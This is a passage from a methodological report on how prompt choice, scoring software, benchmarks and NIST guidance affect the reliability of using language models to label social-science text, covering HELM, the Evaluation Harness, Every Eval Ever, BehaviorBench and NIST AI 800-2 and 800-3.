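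Many researchers fall between honest error and manipulation. Desai and colleagues found that in eight of the 27 papers in the journal audit, researchers had refined prompts by informal trial and error against reference data. This is reasonable as long as the researcher judges each prompt by its agreement with human labels and hasn't yet looked at the regression. Once she has seen which prompt supports her hypothesis, her choice is suspect even if she sincerely thinks that prompt works best.

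### How much newer models help

In Baumann and colleagues' test, larger models made fewer errors, but with diminishing returns. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters in the Llama family lowered the risk of error from 37% to 32%. All of those models are now old.

The 2026 evidence is more encouraging. Nakamura and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found recent LLMs about as consistent with human coders as the coders were with each other. For most models, small changes to the prompt had more effect on texts that the human coders also disagreed about. Once the codebook was clear, techniques such as assigning the model a role added little. This suggests that much of the remaining sensitivity comes from ambiguous texts and vague rules, which a better model cannot fully fix. But the study compared labels rather than regression results, so we can't tell from it how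 far the 31% has fallen.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, used tasks with known answers. In one, they asked 20 models whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews date from 2020, before such tools were widely available, so every "yes" is presumably wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, made no mistakes when given the reviews one at a time, but called 11% to 13% of them AI-written when given batches of ten. Researchers often use batches just to save money, and few would think this could affect their findings. None of the five newest models, from April and May 2026, wrongly flagged 3% or more of the reviews in any setup that gave usable results.

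In the other task, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. They should pick the second day about half the time. Several of the newest models still exceeded 53%, the threshold Thomas and colleagues set for a false effect. But with 100 pairs of diaries, a result needs to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two setups did, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

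So newer models probably make fewer of these errors, especially on clear-cut tasks, but Sonnet 4.6's trouble with batches is a reason to keep checking each new model.

### What the remedies cost

Ordinary preregistration, in which a researcher publishes her plan before collecting data, works poorly with LLMs because she can privately test 50 prompts in an afternoon and then preregister the one that worked best. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose that she preregister the whole procedure and run it on the next suitable model released, which she cannot have tested. In their data, this would have blocked 17 of 23 false effects on the peer reviews and 32 of 44 on the diaries. Some of that success is probably chance, since random noise that lifts one model's result just over a low threshold will often fail to lift the next model's. Real effects held up about as well on the next model as they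 did when the researchers measured again with the same model.

The average wait for a new model was about two weeks. A more serious drawback is that the researcher commits to a model that nobody has validated on her task. She can set conditions in advance, such as a minimum score on human-labelled posts, and move on to the next release if the model fails. Even then, the study would not catch a false effect that most models produce.

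Another option is multiverse analysis, which means running every reasonable combination of model and prompt and reporting all the results. This makes it easy to see when a finding depends on the choice of model or prompt, but someone must still decide which combinations are reasonable, and Thomas and colleagues consider the approach inadequate protection against p-hacking. Computational failures also make it more work than it sounds. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reports that these failures were much more common than the literature suggests, and that some models returned arbitrary text no parser could turn into a label.

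Averaging over a few models and prompts costs less than a full multiverse. In Messing's safety example, three models and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The researcher with 20,000 posts would need 180,000 labels. Using every combination, with eight repeated runs of each, would have cut the error by only another 5% at 120 times the original cost. Choosing the model that does best on a human-labelled sample is cheaper still, but in Baumann and colleagues' test it lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion by only about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

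Nakamura and colleagues would instead use disagreement between models to find ambiguous posts. If 1,800 of the 20,000 posts are clearly offensive and another 800 could reasonably go either way, the researcher reports that between 9% and 13% are offensive. The range reflects the ambiguity, but one that wide may be useless for comparing two groups. The method also depends on the models disagreeing about ambiguous posts. If they all count friendly swearing as offensive, only human labels will reveal the mistake. Statistical estimators that combine a human-coded sample with the LLM's labels can correct for such errors, although in Baumann and colleagues' tests they also missed more real effects.

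## Shared benchmarks, test software and a common format for results

Computer scientists ran into the problem of incomparable results early because they wanted to rank models, but each developer tested its own models in its own way. They tried to standardise the tests, then the software that runs them, and most recently the format for recording results.

### HELM and the Evaluation Harness

HELM, from Stanford University, fixed the questions, prompts and metrics together. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) chose 16 core scenarios, each combining a task, a subject area and a language, such as answering questions about news in English. They found that earlier work had tested the average model on only 17.9% of these scenarios. Some prominent models had no scenario in common, so nobody could compare them.

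The Stanford team ran 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions, which raised the figure to 96%. HELM also included 26 specialised scenarios, for a total of 42. On the core scenarios, the team measured accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness (to changes such as typing errors), fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

Liang and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, with five solved examples. They kept the prompts simple on purpose and warned that a model that did badly with them might do well with others. Using the same prompts makes sense for ranking models, but less so for a researcher who wants good labels, because the best prompt differs from model to model. Even HELM made an exception in Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), which used the same prompts for every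 model except Claude.

According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the code since June 1, 2026, but they add no new evaluations to the leaderboards.

The Language Model Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, is a software library for running many benchmarks on many models, and it is still in active development. Its developers leave the choice of benchmark to the user but supply a default way to run each one (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*).

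Biderman and colleagues choose the Harness's defaults by a fixed order of priority. If model trainers agree on a procedure, the Harness uses it. Otherwise it uses the benchmark's official code if that is clear, then whatever procedure evaluators agree on, and finally the developers' own preference among the common versions. Trainers come first partly because they are hard to persuade and often let nobody else run their models. This is a practical way to get people to use the same procedure, but agreement among trainers is weak evidence that the procedure measures the right thing.

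The software also changes. In May 2026, Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) released version 0.4.12 of *lm-evaluation-harness*, which corrected several faults. One had corrupted answers containing brackets in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Another had removed the question from items in RACE, a reading test. A paper that names the Harness without its version number therefore leaves out a detail that could affect its scores.

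### From a test question to a score

Most well-known benchmarks are multiple-choice because of what Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem. Two answers can mean the same thing in different words, and the best automatic tools for recognising this are the language models under test. Offering four fixed options avoids the problem, but evaluators still have many decisions to make.

MMLU, for example, has four-option questions in 57 subjects. The software puts each question into a prompt template, usually after five solved examples, and sends it to the model. It then converts the response into one of the four options, compares that with the answer key, and averages the results. Biderman and colleagues report that scores shift by several percentage points depending on whether the average gives equal weight to each question or to each subject.

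The conversion step can matter much more. Suppose the correct answer is A, and the model's most likely next tokens are "The" (probability 0.40), "A" (0.20), "B" (0.10), "C" (0.05) and "D" (0.05).

- If the software compares only the four letters, A wins and the model scores a point.
- If it takes the text the model would actually produce, it gets "The", which matches no option, so the model scores nothing.
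- If it compares the probabilities of the complete answers, it adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of all their tokens. Suppose this gives −14 for answer A, which has 10 tokens, and −12 for answer C, which has 6. Then C wins and the model scores nothing. But if the software divides by length, A gets −1.4 per token and C gets −2.0, so A wins after all.

The model is the same throughout, and so is its response to the question.

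### How LLaMA-65B got two different scores

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the software. The company ran eight models through HELM, the benchmark's original code and the version of the Harness behind the leaderboard. Four of them show the pattern:

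| Model | HELM | Original code | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7% | 63.6% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 33.9% | 35.1% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6% | 26.2% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B came first under HELM and the original code, but behind Falcon-40B under the Harness.

The prompts differed slightly. The original code and HELM opened with a line naming the subject, while the Harness left out that line and added the word "Choices" before the options. The scoring differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters, HELM checked the letter the model produced, and the Harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers.

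Hugging Face did not test these differences separately, so the table alone doesn't show which mattered most. But scoring complete answers was probably the main cause. HELM's prompts also differed slightly from the original code's, yet their scores were within 2.4 points of each other for all eight models. Contributors later rewrote the Harness version to work like the original code, and its scores then matched.

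The Harness did not lower every model's score. GPT-NeoX-20B scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when it had to choose a letter, but did better when the Harness scored complete answers. Biderman and colleagues found a much larger gap for the same model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where it scored 26.5% with lettered options and 72.4% with another format. The model could answer many of the questions but could not handle the lettered format, so a low score does not always mean that a model lacks the knowledge.

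The researcher labelling offensive posts faces the same choice. If the model begins its reply with "This post" instead of "1" or "0", a program that looks for a digit at the start will find no label, while one that compares the probabilities of "1" and "0" will always find one, even when the model would have refused to answer.

Changes in format affect recent models less. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares the prompts that four popular software libraries use for GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, and no two are the same. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores varied about as much when it repeated the test without changing anything.

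Differences between the companies that host models are now a bigger problem. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosts and got different scores. Some hosts returned empty answers or cut answers off early. One host never received the setting for how much the model should reason, so the model performed alike at all three levels. Social scientists often rent open models from such hosts, and naming the model and its settings would not reveal these faults.

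### Every Eval Ever

Since people will probably go on using different software, another approach is to standardise only the record of each result. In February 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched Every Eval Ever, a common file format and public repository for these records. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) divides each record into five blocks. The last column shows how the researcher might record her test of Model B, the better of the two models compared in the first section.

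| Block | What it holds | Her test of Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test and where the result comes from | Her own run |
| Model | Which model, and how the tester reached it | Model name and hosting company |
| Settings | Temperature, length limit and so on | Temperature 0 |
| Results | Each score, with its range and whether higher is better | F1 of 0.73, from 0 to 1, higher is better |
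| Items (optional) | Prompt, output, reference answer and score for each item | 100 posts with both sets of labels |

Her codebook and the agreement between her coders matter just as much, but they would probably have to go into a free field for additional details.

Most contributors don't have to fill in records by hand. Converters turn the output of HELM, the Harness and Inspect AI (test software from the UK's AI Security Institute) into the common format, and contributors have also written converters for public leaderboards. A program then checks that each record has the required fields and the right types of data, but it can't check whether the score is correct. Accepted records are permanent, and contributors handle errors through corrections and retractions. The repository contains both LLaMA-65B scores as valid records, each with the software that produced it.

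By May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results in 31 original formats, for 2,273 benchmarks and 22,235 models. The model count is probably inflated, because the project's list of the most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet".

Batzner and colleagues require only a few fields so that contributors can add older results, so many records lack the information needed to explain why results differ. The platform that ran the model, where Epoch AI found problems, is missing from about 98% of the results. Averaged across the formats, only 23% of results include the temperature.

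Where the details exist, they can settle apparent contradictions. One case concerns perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text, where lower is better. The formula is

perplexity = e^(L / N)

where L is the model's total prediction error on the text and N is the text's length. Some software counts length in tokens and some in words. For Llama-2-7B the first gives 5.47 and the second 8.79, from exactly the same L. Someone who compared the two numbers could conclude that one version of the model was much worse.

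The team also re-ran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the scores item by item with HELM's published ones. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched, and random variation in the models' answers could explain the rest. The item-by-item comparison also revealed two faults that an average score would have hidden. On one benchmark, the team could not compare any scores because a change in the data software had reordered the rows, so the same instructions now selected different items. On another, HELM's official records for a model called Pythia contained empty answers, all scored zero, while the new run produced real answers.

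OpenEval, a separate repository, is built around such item-level data. It stores more than 225,000 test items from 64 benchmarks and over 8 million model responses. Researchers can use it to see which questions a model got wrong and whether those questions resemble their own material.

### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer on top of Every Eval Ever that shows readers what is missing from a result. It combines Every Eval Ever's records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and matches different names for the same thing. Each score can then be listed with the exact test, the metric and the source. For example, the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH refers to accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

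For each result or benchmark, the cards show whether the record has the basic settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports of it differ. Applied to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, this gave a bleak picture:

- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting, most often the length limit or the temperature.
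- The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation.
- Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

The documentation figure of 10.7%, or three of 28 fields, looks worse than it is. Many of the other fields come from automatically generated benchmark descriptions, which existed for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark had none, so it could hardly have scored well. Two more fields, including one for a link to a preregistration, were empty for every benchmark.

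Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to public reporting itself. This is probably mostly right, but a setting can also be missing because nobody copied it from the original paper. The 5% threshold also ignores chance variation, and repeated runs on a small test such as GPQA-Diamond can differ by that much. The most robust finding seems to be that most scores come from only one party, which matters because that party is sometimes the model's developer. For 180 pairs with scores from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders'.

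The cards don't include grades or pass marks. They can show that two scores for LLaMA-65B came from different scoring rules, but someone still has to choose a rule. Hugging Face considered choosing the rule that gave the highest average score, since it would bring out the most ability, but worried that comparing only the four answer letters helps weak models too much. The choice is easier for an applied researcher. If her program will read labels from the text a model generates, she should test the model that way, even if leaderboards use a different rule.

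### Why social science has few benchmarks

Few of these benchmarks contain the kind of task a social scientist needs. In *BenCSSmark*, Chatelain, Ollion and colleagues (2026) offer several explanations for this gap, which they find odd because social scientists produce dozens of carefully labelled datasets each year.

Social scientists have never used benchmarks to build up knowledge the way machine-learning researchers do. They report how well a model did in their own study, and if they share their labelled data at all, it is in a format nobody else uses. Computer scientists have concentrated on tasks with commercial uses, such as sentiment analysis and hate speech detection.

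The most fundamental reason is that social scientists often don't want a standard task. They disagree about what "populism" or "social class" means, and new questions need new categories. Chatelain and colleagues give the example of a researcher who studied messages to politicians and had to separate hateful messages from merely critical ones and from supportive ones. No existing tool made these distinctions, so she built her own classifier.

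BenCSSmark collects such datasets instead of replacing them with a few standard tasks. It has 27 so far, all in French. The tasks include telling hateful from critical comments in political tweets, finding unattributed quotations in newspapers, and identifying research abstracts about gender or social class. The team describes each dataset by its concept, type of text and period, as well as its general type of task. They point out that detecting how today's social media posts frame an issue is a different task from detecting how early twentieth-century newspapers did, even though computer scientists would give both the same name.

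For the data they labelled themselves, Chatelain and colleagues publish every annotator's label alongside the agreed one, so users can check whether a model's "errors" are on posts the annotators also disagreed about. Other datasets were labelled by a single expert. Chatelain and colleagues value these for the expert's knowledge of the subject, but with only one set of labels, nobody can measure agreement or tell an expert judgement from a slip. This is a weakness in a test set because a mistaken label counts against every model that gets the item right.

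The project also aims to get developers to improve their models on social science tasks. That could well work, since developers pay close attention to benchmarks. Better models would benefit even researchers who never look at the scores.

### BehaviorBench

BehaviorBench is a more conventional benchmark, with a fixed set of tasks and a ranking. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, tested 20 models on 12 tasks of four kinds:

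| Kind of task | Example | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | Guess a person's answer to a survey item from their demographics | Economic games and a personality survey |
| Playing strategically | Choose a number closest to two-thirds of the group's average | Records of human players |
| Inferring traits | Guess a person's age from their personality scores | Personality survey |
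| Applying knowledge | Answer questions from an economics olympiad | Contests from 2018 to 2025 and journal abstracts |

Eight of the tasks have two scores. One measures how well the model predicts each person's answers, and the other measures how closely the distribution of its predictions matches the distribution of human answers. Huang and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance for the second score. For a survey item, this is the average number of scale points the predicted answers would have to move to match the distribution of real ones.

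These scores can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly over a scale from 1 to 5. A model that always answers 3 is off by 1.2 points per person on average, and its Wasserstein distance is also 1.2. A model that draws its answers at random from the true distribution has a distance of about 0 in a large sample, but is off by 1.6 points per person on average. The first model is better at predicting individuals, even though it predicts the same answer for everyone.

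The real results show a similar tension between predicting individuals and matching the spread. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked third for individuals and ninth for the spread, while Centaur-70B, which was trained on data from psychology experiments, ranked eighteenth for individuals and second for the spread. Of the seven models near the top of either ranking, six were general-purpose, and their predictions had only 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation, compared with 93% for Centaur-70B. Judging whether such models can stand in for study participants requires evidence from particular studies.

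No model predicted individuals well. The best got 32.4% of survey answers right from demographics alone, and 49.0% when also given the person's answers to all the other items. In games with choices from 0 to 100, the best predictions of a player's next move were off by 17.7 on average. The best models won only 17% of the number-guessing games, though how bad that is depends on group size. In a group of ten, the average player would win about 10% of the time.

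Huang and colleagues then trained two open models on more data of the same kinds. This improved the models' match to the spread of human answers by 46% to 63%, but improved their predictions for individuals by only 4% to 12%. The training and test examples did not overlap but came from the same sources, so the gains may not carry over to a different survey or game.

The overall ranking is harder to use than the separate results. It orders models by the share of other models each one beats, averaged over tasks, a method borrowed from HELM. A model could therefore rise in the ranking because someone added weak competitors.

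### Using a general score in a particular study

BehaviorBench shows how little a model's score on one task can reveal about its performance on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 95.6% of the economics olympiad questions correctly but predicted only 30.5% of survey answers from demographics. Its economics score would be a very poor reason to choose it for simulating survey respondents. These tasks are very different, but earlier sections gave examples of models whose performance varied widely between tasks that looked alike.

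Contested concepts cause a different problem, because a test set has to treat some definition as correct. Suppose a benchmark for detecting protests follows the ACLED codebook, which excludes violent events. A model that correctly applies the Crowd Counting Consortium's broader definition would lose points on every riot. Publishing all annotators' labels, as BenCSSmark does, helps when people disagree about how to apply a definition, but not when the researcher is using a different one.

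Contamination can inflate even a relevant score, because anyone can download a public benchmark and train a model on it. For *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers trained "cheating" models on the public test sets of all ten scenarios in HELM-lite, a smaller version of HELM. Developers can also raise a score without using the test items. Biderman and colleagues describe people who trained models to suit the exact answer format of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

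Hugging Face replaced that leaderboard's tests in 2024 because models had become too good for them and answers had leaked into training data. According to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, some models moved by as many as 59 places in the rankings. The new tests were also harder, so leaked answers may not explain all of the change.

Keeping some items private helps only if they really are private. *Pass or Fail?* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, 2026) presents two benchmarks built from Greek school and university entrance exams, with the 2019 questions left out of one and the 2026 questions left out of the other. The models ranked in much the same order on these questions as on the rest, which is reassuring. But the exams are public, so models could have seen the 2019 questions. The 2026 questions are a better test because they are so recent.

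A researcher's own hand-labelled posts have an advantage here, because no model can have memorised labels she has never published, even if it has seen the posts. If she adds the labels to a public benchmark, later models may learn them, so she would do well to keep some unpublished.

For a new concept, a shared benchmark can't replace her own labelled sample, but it can save her work. Scores on similar tasks in the same language are a reasonable way to pick three or four models to try from the dozens available. She can also use a benchmark to test her software before labelling 20,000 posts. If a model usually scores 80% and she gets 60%, her program may be misreading the answers, or the company hosting the model may be cutting them off.

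The case for a shared test set is much stronger when many teams measure the same thing with the same codebook. Researchers who study party manifestos, for instance, often use one established set of categories. They could share a large labelled sample covering many countries and decades, keep part of it hidden, and report each new model's errors by country, period and category. A team could then look up how a model performs on manifestos like its own, and label new texts only where the shared sample has too few similar ones.

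## Guidance from NIST and an international network of governments

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has published several documents on testing language models since January 2026. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that test models or systems built on them, but a sociologist labelling posts with a model faces many of the same choices.

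### NIST AI 800-2, stage by stage

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) released a draft of NIST AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge. The draft divides evaluation into three stages. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reviews the practices in each stage one by one.

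The first stage is to define the objective and choose benchmarks that serve it. Measuring how a model usually performs requires different tests from measuring its worst behaviour. The draft lists measuring the worst case as an emerging practice for high-stakes uses. It also identifies contamination as a risk in choosing a benchmark.

The second stage is to design the protocol, write the code, run the test and look for bugs. Four principles guide the design: comparability between models, similarity to real use (external validity), cost control and good model performance. These can conflict, since writing a separate prompt for each model improves performance but means the models are no longer tested in the same way. The draft also covers prompt sensitivity and how many times to run each item.

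The third stage is analysis and reporting. The draft names two sources of random variation, the model's own randomness and the choice of test items. The prompt's format may add variation that the analysis misses. Evaluators should consider publishing results for each item as well as averages, and releasing transcripts is another emerging practice. They should also qualify their claims, for example by writing "Model B found 8 of 10 offensive posts under this codebook" instead of "Model B detects offensive language."

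NIST does not seem to have published a final version. Its list of news from the centre showed none in early December 2026, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the January draft.

### What critics wanted changed

The Princeton researchers think the draft concentrates too much on accuracy. They ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through more than 500 benchmark runs, and found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability had barely improved. By reliability they mean more than this report does. Their term covers four things:

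- consistency, or whether the system behaves the same way each time
- robustness to reworded instructions and technical faults
- predictability, or whether the system can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, or how much harm its failures cause

They want NIST to make reliability a fifth design principle and to require repeated runs, which the draft treats mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They ran each task five times. They call their findings preliminary, and the models they tested are now old. They tested agents, which carry out tasks on their own, so the results may not apply to labelling.

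Their point about consistency applies here too, but a social scientist may prefer errors that are less consistent. Suppose two models each label 90% of posts correctly. The first always fails on the same posts, and the second fails on different posts each time. Princeton University's researchers prefer the first kind of failure because an engineer can find the pattern and fix it. But voting can reduce the second kind. If each run has an independent 90% chance of being right on every post, a majority vote over five runs is right about 99% of the time. The same vote leaves the first model at 90%, and if its errors are concentrated in one group of posts, they can create a false finding. Real models fall in between, since they tend to give varying labels on borderline posts and repeat their mistakes on others.

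The comment also reports that some answer keys in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, were wrong, which made agents that were confident and correct look overconfident. When the researchers used only verified tasks, predictability scores rose for almost every agent. A researcher who sends only low-confidence posts to human coders could run into the same problem, because errors in her reference labels would make the model's confidence look less informative than it is.

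Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups, including the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), criticised the first stage, when evaluators decide what to measure. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) draws on a test of whether several LLMs steered home buyers by race when recommending houses. The groups concluded that the first stage involves the choices with the highest stakes, and that even a well-run evaluation can miss discrimination if nobody set out to look for it. They asked NIST to recommend testing for discrimination and reporting results separately for each protected group in areas such as housing, lending and employment. They also asked for human review alongside automated scoring, because manual checks in the housing test had found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the software missed.

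Reporting results separately for each group would help many social scientists who have no interest in discrimination law. In the earlier example of politics and sports posts, prompt B's false alarm rate was 2% for politics posts (18 of 900 harmless posts) and 6% for sports posts (54 of 900). Anyone who saw both rates would distrust the difference prompt B produced between the two groups.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to take more account of readers without technical training, who increasingly rely on evaluation results to make decisions about certification and insurance.

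NIST may never reply publicly to these comments. When it opened the comment period, it said it did not plan to publish the feedback, so a final version may be the only way to see which comments had an effect.

### AI 800-3 and two kinds of accuracy

Suppose a researcher has 20,000 posts, 100 of them hand-coded, and a model labels 80% of those 100 correctly. The researcher wants to know how accurate the model will be on the other 19,900. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, calls accuracy on the 100 posts benchmark accuracy and accuracy on the rest generalized accuracy.

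The estimate can be 80% in both cases and still have a different margin of error. Take two models that both average 80%, and suppose the researcher runs each of the 100 posts five times:

| | Model C: always right on 80 posts, always wrong on 20 | Model D: 80% chance of being right on any post |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between posts | 0.16 | 0 |
| Variance between runs on the same post | 0 | 0.16 |
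| Standard error for these 100 posts | 0 points | 1.8 points |
| Standard error for all similar posts | 4 points | 1.8 points |

With N posts and R runs of each, the calculation is roughly:

- squared standard error for these posts = run variance / (N × R)
- squared standard error for all similar posts = (post variance / N) + run variance / (N × R)

The second line is Messing's formula with one prompt and one model. The researcher would learn nothing new about Model C from another hundred runs, because it would give the same answers again. She would have to hand-code more posts instead, though more runs would help with Model D.

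Evaluators often compute a margin of error by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by √N. For Model C, this gives 0.4 / 10, or 4 percentage points. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, this method is valid for generalized accuracy but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without any clear difference on the wider class of questions.

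Generalized accuracy is arguably easier to defend in social science than in most AI testing, because the researcher can draw her 100 posts at random from the 20,000 she wants to label. She loses this advantage if she hand-codes whichever posts come first. There is no complete list of possible science exam questions to draw from, so "all similar questions" remains vague.

### A model with ability and difficulty

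Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI testing. A simplified version looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

Here p is the probability that an LLM gets an item right, a is the LLM's ability and d is the item's difficulty. Each LLM has its own fixed value of a. The difficulties are random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0, and the combination of fixed and random parts is why statisticians call the model "mixed". It gives probabilities such as these:

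| Item | Difficulty | LLM with ability 1 | LLM with ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 88% | 95% |
| Typical | 0 | 73% | 88% |
| Hard | 2 | 27% | 50% |

Generalized accuracy is the average of p over the distribution of item difficulties. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5, the LLM with ability 1 has a generalized accuracy of about 67%. This is lower than its 73% on a typical item because hard items lower the average more than easy ones raise it.

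Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to 22 LLMs on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages, but with narrower confidence intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

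The method also distinguishes benchmarks with similar average scores. The LLMs scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one of word problems about small tables and one on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, they tended to get each question consistently right or wrong, as Model C does. On the logic task, their answers to each question were less consistent and their success rates varied less between questions, which is closer to Model D's pattern. More runs would therefore improve the estimate more on the logic task.

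Estimates of difficulty can also reveal problems with the test questions. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 LLMs, but the question writers' difficulty ratings were weak predictors of which questions the LLMs would get wrong. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and LLMs, or that the writers' ratings may be inaccurate even for people.

A social scientist who tries several LLMs on the same hand-coded posts could use the method to find posts where nearly all the LLMs disagree with the reference label. Some of these posts will be hard, but others will have a mistaken reference label or fall under an unclear codebook rule. The simplified model doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also assumes that the same posts are hard for every LLM, which is false if only one LLM labels friendly swearing as abuse.

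### The international network's document

NIST's draft also shaped an international document. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced a preliminary list of agreed practices in February. The network's *Best Practice* followed in July with fuller guidance for outside evaluators who run existing tests.

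Its most useful contribution is to separate the comparability of scoring from the comparability of prompts and settings. Scoring should always use the same criteria and graders for every model, because otherwise a difference in scores might come from the grading. How strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose. An evaluator testing how a particular prompt works should keep everything else the same, but one measuring what each model can do should look for a prompt that suits that model, because a poor prompt reveals little about its ability.

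This partly resolves the conflict between HELM's identical prompts and the experiments in which no prompt was best for every model. A researcher choosing between two LLMs can write a different prompt for each, as long as she scores both against the same hand-coded posts. Once she starts labelling, though, she is comparing groups of posts. She should then use one model and one prompt throughout, because otherwise a difference between posts about politics and posts about sport might come from the prompt.

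The rule that scoring must be comparable can't help two teams that define a protest differently, a case the document does not deal with.

The network also advises evaluators to divide their items into three separate sets, with two to five items for exploring, 70% to 80% for refining the prompt, and 20% to 30% for the final score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of a set usually matters more. If the researcher has hand-coded 500 posts and 10% are offensive, a final set of 120 would contain only about 12 offensive posts, close to the ten that made Model B's recall so uncertain in the first section. She would do better to refine the prompt on 100 posts and keep 400 for the final score. That set would contain about 40 offensive posts, and a recall of 0.80 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.65 to 0.9.

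The document leaves out a good deal:

- how to build a new evaluation
- how to interpret the results
- tests of a model's safeguards
- tests of agents
- assessments that need specialist expertise
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do
- "open-world" evaluations, an emerging field
- studies of how much AI improves people's own performance

The first two exclusions matter most for social scientists, who often need a test for a concept of their own and always have to interpret the result. The exclusion of behavioural tendencies probably also rules out most work with simulated participants, which studies how a model answers rather than how well. NIST has begun to cover the last item on the list in a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

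### TEVV-Athlon and formal standards

In August 2026, NIST tried a more general approach with another draft, NIST AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. It describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment to fit an organisation's own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The finished assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The comment period closed on October 6.

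The risk consultant Larry Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. The researcher comparing politics and sports posts might apply them like this:

| Stage | What she might do |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organize | State that she needs to compare how often the two groups of posts are offensive |
| Define and construct | Define "offensive", and hand-code a random sample from each group |
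| Apply and measure | Run the model and count misses and false alarms in each group |
| Synthesize and interrogate | Ask whether different error rates could explain her finding |

The last stage includes the interpretation that the international network leaves out. The method also starts from the purpose of the study, so it suits contested concepts better than a fixed benchmark does. However, its results are harder to compare, because two teams could follow all four stages and finish with different definitions, samples and metrics. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests, so this flexibility is deliberate.

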